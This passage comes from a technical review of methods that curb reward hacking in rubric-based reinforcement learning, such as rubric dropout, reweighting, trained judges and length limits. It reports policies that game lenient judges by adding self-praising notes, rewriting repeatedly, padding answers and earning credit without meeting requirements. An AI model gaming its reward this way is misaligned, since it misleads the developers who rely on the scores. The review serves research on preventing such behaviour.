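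Dropout doesn't make the judge any stricter, however. At step 600 in science, with the 8-billion-parameter policy, GPT-4o-mini credited and Claude rejected 34.7% of all criteria with 50% dropout, compared with 43.4% without it. When a criterion is kept, an answer that omits the required action can still earn the points. *MetaRubric* (2026) calls this *vacuous credit* and argues that credit should depend on whether the answer covers the requirement and supports it with evidence.

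### Dropping overlapping criteria together

Many rubrics repeat the same requirement in several criteria. In one medical rubric, about the age at which children get nursemaid's elbow, three criteria concern the upper age limit. The first requires the answer to note that the injury is less common after 5 and very rare after 7, the second to explain why it declines after about 5, and the third to include a section titled "Upper Age Limit" that states the same ages. If dropout hides only one of these criteria, the others still reward much the same text.

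If $r$ criteria always get the same verdict and each is dropped independently with probability $f$, all of them are dropped together with probability $f^r$. With $f = 0.5$ and three criteria, that happens on average on one step in eight. *Block Dropout* groups such criteria by comparing their wording once, then drops each group as a unit. The requirement they share is then dropped with probability $f$, which in this example is on average half the steps.

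Criteria with similar wording can set different requirements. One science rubric covers a problem about the probability that a die shows neither a multiple of 5 nor an odd number. One of its groups combines the criteria about multiples of 5 and odd numbers, which are separate steps in the solution. Dropping both hides more of the reasoning than removing a duplicate would.

Block Dropout scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout in all six combinations of subject and policy size. The 2.8-point gain comes from the medical policy that Yang, Guo and colleagues trained twice with each method, but they compared only the later runs. In the earlier runs, ordinary dropout scored higher, at 26.2 against 25.1. Averaged over both runs, Block Dropout's lead is less than a point. The three science gains, of 1.5 to 2.2 points, come from single runs and could also be partly noise.

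### Changing how much each criterion counts

POW3R, introduced in *Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally* (Tyagi, Guo and colleagues, 2026), concentrates training on the criteria from which the current policy can learn most, whereas dropout spreads it over many criteria. POW3R raises a criterion's weight when the answers to a prompt differ on it and lowers the weight when they mostly agree. Evaluation still uses the original human weights.

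Yang, Guo and colleagues tested POW3R on their medical task. Late in training, its reference score was 27.0%, compared with 28.2% for ordinary training and 30.1% for 50% dropout, and it scored below ordinary training at every checkpoint in that period. They suggest that the criteria on which answers differ are often the ones the policy is learning to exploit, so giving those criteria extra weight would speed up the exploitation.

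The comparison is weaker than it sounds because it rests on one run, and the 1.2-point deficit is smaller than the gap between the two identical dropout runs. The tested version of POW3R also left out two parts of the original method, balancing weights within categories of criteria and smoothing them over time. Tyagi worked on both studies, though, so a misunderstanding of POW3R is unlikely.

Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, replace the weighted sum altogether. Item response theory comes from educational testing, where it estimates a student's ability from the pattern of right and wrong answers. Here each criterion has a difficulty $b_j$ and a discrimination $a_j$, which measures how sharply it separates good answers from poor ones. A small network predicts both from the prompt and the criterion's wording, and keeps learning from new verdicts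 during training. An answer of quality $z$ meets criterion $j$ with probability

$$P_j(z) = \Phi\big(a_j(z - b_j)\big)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The reward is the value of $z$ that best explains all the verdicts on an answer, given a prior belief that most answers are near average. Surprising verdicts have the most influence. Meeting a criterion that most answers miss raises the estimate a lot, and missing one that most answers meet lowers it a lot. Two answers with equal points can therefore earn different rewards, which breaks ties.

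Training Qwen3.5-4B with this reward raised the average share of criteria met across four sets of rubrics by 1.7 points compared with the usual weighted fraction, and by 2.8 to 5.6 points on the hardest medical and science criteria. The method can also choose which criteria to judge, and with half of them judged, the policy scored within 0.1 points of ordinary training with the full rubric. For RaR's medical set, halving the verdicts would save 1.2 million separate judge calls on each pass, although a developer whose judge marks the whole rubric in one call would save much less.

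The reward ignores the rubric author's weights, so the criterion on the safe dose would count for more than one on a minor remark only if it also better separated good answers from bad ones. Yazdani and colleagues assume that better answers are always more likely to meet each criterion. The "immulcifiers" criterion breaks that assumption, because a good answer would decline to explain a meaningless word. The network could reduce this criterion's influence but not reverse it. The gains are also measured in criteria met, so they don't show whether the answers improved in ways the rubrics omit.

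GRPO gives one advantage to a whole answer, so it can discourage the good parts of a weak one. If an answer about acidosis states the safe dose but does badly on everything else, GRPO makes the sentence about the dose less likely too. *Enhancing Rubric-based RL via Self-Distillation* finds the words that meet a criterion in such an answer and gives them a positive advantage. If no sampled answer meets a criterion, the method shows the policy the criterion and trains it to imitate what it then writes. On medical and science tasks, this took about half as many training steps as ordinary rubric training and gave better final results. It should help most when the rubric is sound, because a policy would also learn a bad criterion faster.

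### A judge trained to apply rubrics

All these methods use the judge's verdicts as they are. The RIFL (Rubric-based Instruction-Following Learning) pipeline, from He and colleagues, also trains the judge. Human annotators read answers and decided whether each criterion was met, giving a reason each time. A copy of Llama 4 Maverick was first trained to imitate these judgments on about 5,000 prompts. It was then trained with reinforcement learning on about 14,000 more, with a reward equal to the share of its verdicts that matched the annotators'. This reward is verifiable because each verdict is a yes or no.

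On held-out answers, the judge's F1 agreement with the annotators rose from 0.515 to 0.656 after imitation and to 0.728 after reinforcement learning. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 0.723. A developer who needs millions of verdicts could therefore pay for annotations and train a judge instead of using a commercial model.

The evidence that the trained judge prevents reward hacking is one example. A user wanted an invitation to a child's dragon-themed party with only five exclamation marks. The policy trained with the original judge wrote an invitation, counted its exclamation marks, and then rewrote the whole text repeatedly until it ran out of space. The policy trained with the trained judge wrote one clean invitation, but it had ten exclamation marks.

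Goel and colleagues improved their judge without annotations. The models small enough for them to run were too lenient as judges, so they told the judge to list a plan's weaknesses before marking the criteria. This made it stricter and brought its verdicts closer to Claude-4-Sonnet's. Showing the judge a reference solution also helped a little, raising a small policy's score from 20.0% to 21.7%.

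For some criteria, a program can replace the judge. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) extracts a value from the answer and compares it with the correct one, then combines these exact checks with the judged criteria in a single reward. Persuasive phrasing doesn't affect a program, although the program could still accept a correct value that appears in the wrong sentence.

### Rules that apply to every answer

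He and colleagues also added the same two questions to every rubric. The first is whether the answer is clean, without "weird artifacts such as very verbose self-evaluation", and the second is whether it is complete, with no cut-off last sentence. Both check for faults, but "yes" is the passing answer, so neither has a negative weight.

These two questions matter more than they normally would because RIFL gives no reward unless an answer meets every criterion. An answer that praises itself therefore loses the whole reward. If the reward were a weighted fraction of the criteria met, with these two and seven others weighted equally, the answer would lose only a ninth.

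He and colleagues report that the two questions fully solved the problem, but their evidence is again an example. A teacher asked for five jokes about numbers for a kindergarten class. The policy trained without the questions added a note after each joke on how it met the requirements, then revised and repeated the set. The policy trained with them wrote five jokes and stopped.

They did measure the effect of the scoring rule. The table gives the percentage of AdvancedIF prompts on which an answer met every criterion, with o3-mini as the judge:

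| Reward | Complex requests | Instructions from earlier turns | System instructions | Published average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 60.7 | 51.0 | 42.4 | 51.4 |
| All or nothing | 66.4 | 56.4 | 51.5 | 58.1 |
| Half all-or-nothing, half fraction | 55.7 | 53.3 | 49.5 | 55.7 |
| Fraction of criteria met | 49.8 | 64.4 | 46.5 | 53.6 |

All-or-nothing scoring came first, but the rest of the table contains errors. The three scores in the mixed row average 52.8, not 55.7, and the corrected average would put that model last among the trained models. The fraction row is also odd. Its score is far below the starting model's in one column and far above every other model's in the next, so the two numbers may have been swapped.

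An all-or-nothing reward barely improved Ant Group's web applications. It may have worked better on AdvancedIF because Llama 4 Maverick already met every criterion on about half of the prompts, so many groups of answers would contain both successes and failures. AdvancedIF also scores answers on an all-or-nothing basis.

The universal requirement in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* has a weaker effect, because the other items still count when an answer is only an overview. The requirement has a weight of 100. In one of the paper's checklists, the five other items total 420, so the requirement makes up 19% of the score. In another, the two other items total 175, so it makes up 36%. On a long checklist, an overview that names every topic could keep most of its score.

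When Rezaei and colleagues added a rule against unnecessary material to their human-written rubrics, the policy's AlpacaEval win rate fell slightly but its length-corrected win rate rose. That would be expected if the rule made answers shorter.

Goel and colleagues' 750-word limit on research plans is stricter, since a longer plan loses a full point. A program enforces it at no cost, and the starting model already followed the required format more than 99% of the time.

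The limit stopped plans from growing but did not stop reward hacking. Around step 120, Claude-4-Sonnet's score began to diverge from the training score, which kept rising. Later plans contained more superfluous detail, which may have misled the training judge. It rated them as more efficient, while Claude-4-Sonnet rated them as less efficient. Goel and colleagues therefore used the policy from step 100.

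### Failures addressed, cost and outside tests

The remedies address different failures, so a developer can combine them. Few tests separate the effect of one remedy from the rest of a training method:

| Remedy | Failure it addresses | Extra cost | Test against a judge not used in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric Dropout | Habits that win the same criterion at every step | None | Yes, by Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
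| Block Dropout | The same, where criteria overlap | One comparison of wording | Yes, by Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| POW3R | Pressure on criteria that teach the policy little | None | Yes, but only in a simplified version |
| Trained judge | Wrongly credited criteria | Annotations for about 19,000 prompts | Only as part of RIFL, by o3-mini |
| RIFL's two questions | Self-praise and unfinished answers | Two more criteria per rubric | Only as part of RIFL, by o3-mini |
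| Universal requirement | Overviews and off-topic material | One more criterion per rubric | On general benchmarks, with mixed results |
| Length limit | Padding | None | Only as part of the whole method, by stronger models and experts |

Dropout has the best evidence, because the researchers compared runs that differed only in the dropout rate and used a stronger judge throughout. Of these remedies, only the universal requirement and the length limit directly discourage unnecessary text, which most rubrics reward. But a length limit doesn't ensure that the remaining words are useful, and shorter answers did no better in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*.

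As a policy improves, its answers also tie more often under a fixed rubric. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) examined groups in which every answer got the same score. All the answers scored at least 0.8 in 95.5% of these groups, and 0.2 or less in only 2.2%. If every answer meets every criterion, scoring on a random subset of the criteria or changing their weights can't break the tie. A stricter judge can separate some answers if part of the credit was undeserved. Otherwise the rubric needs new criteria.
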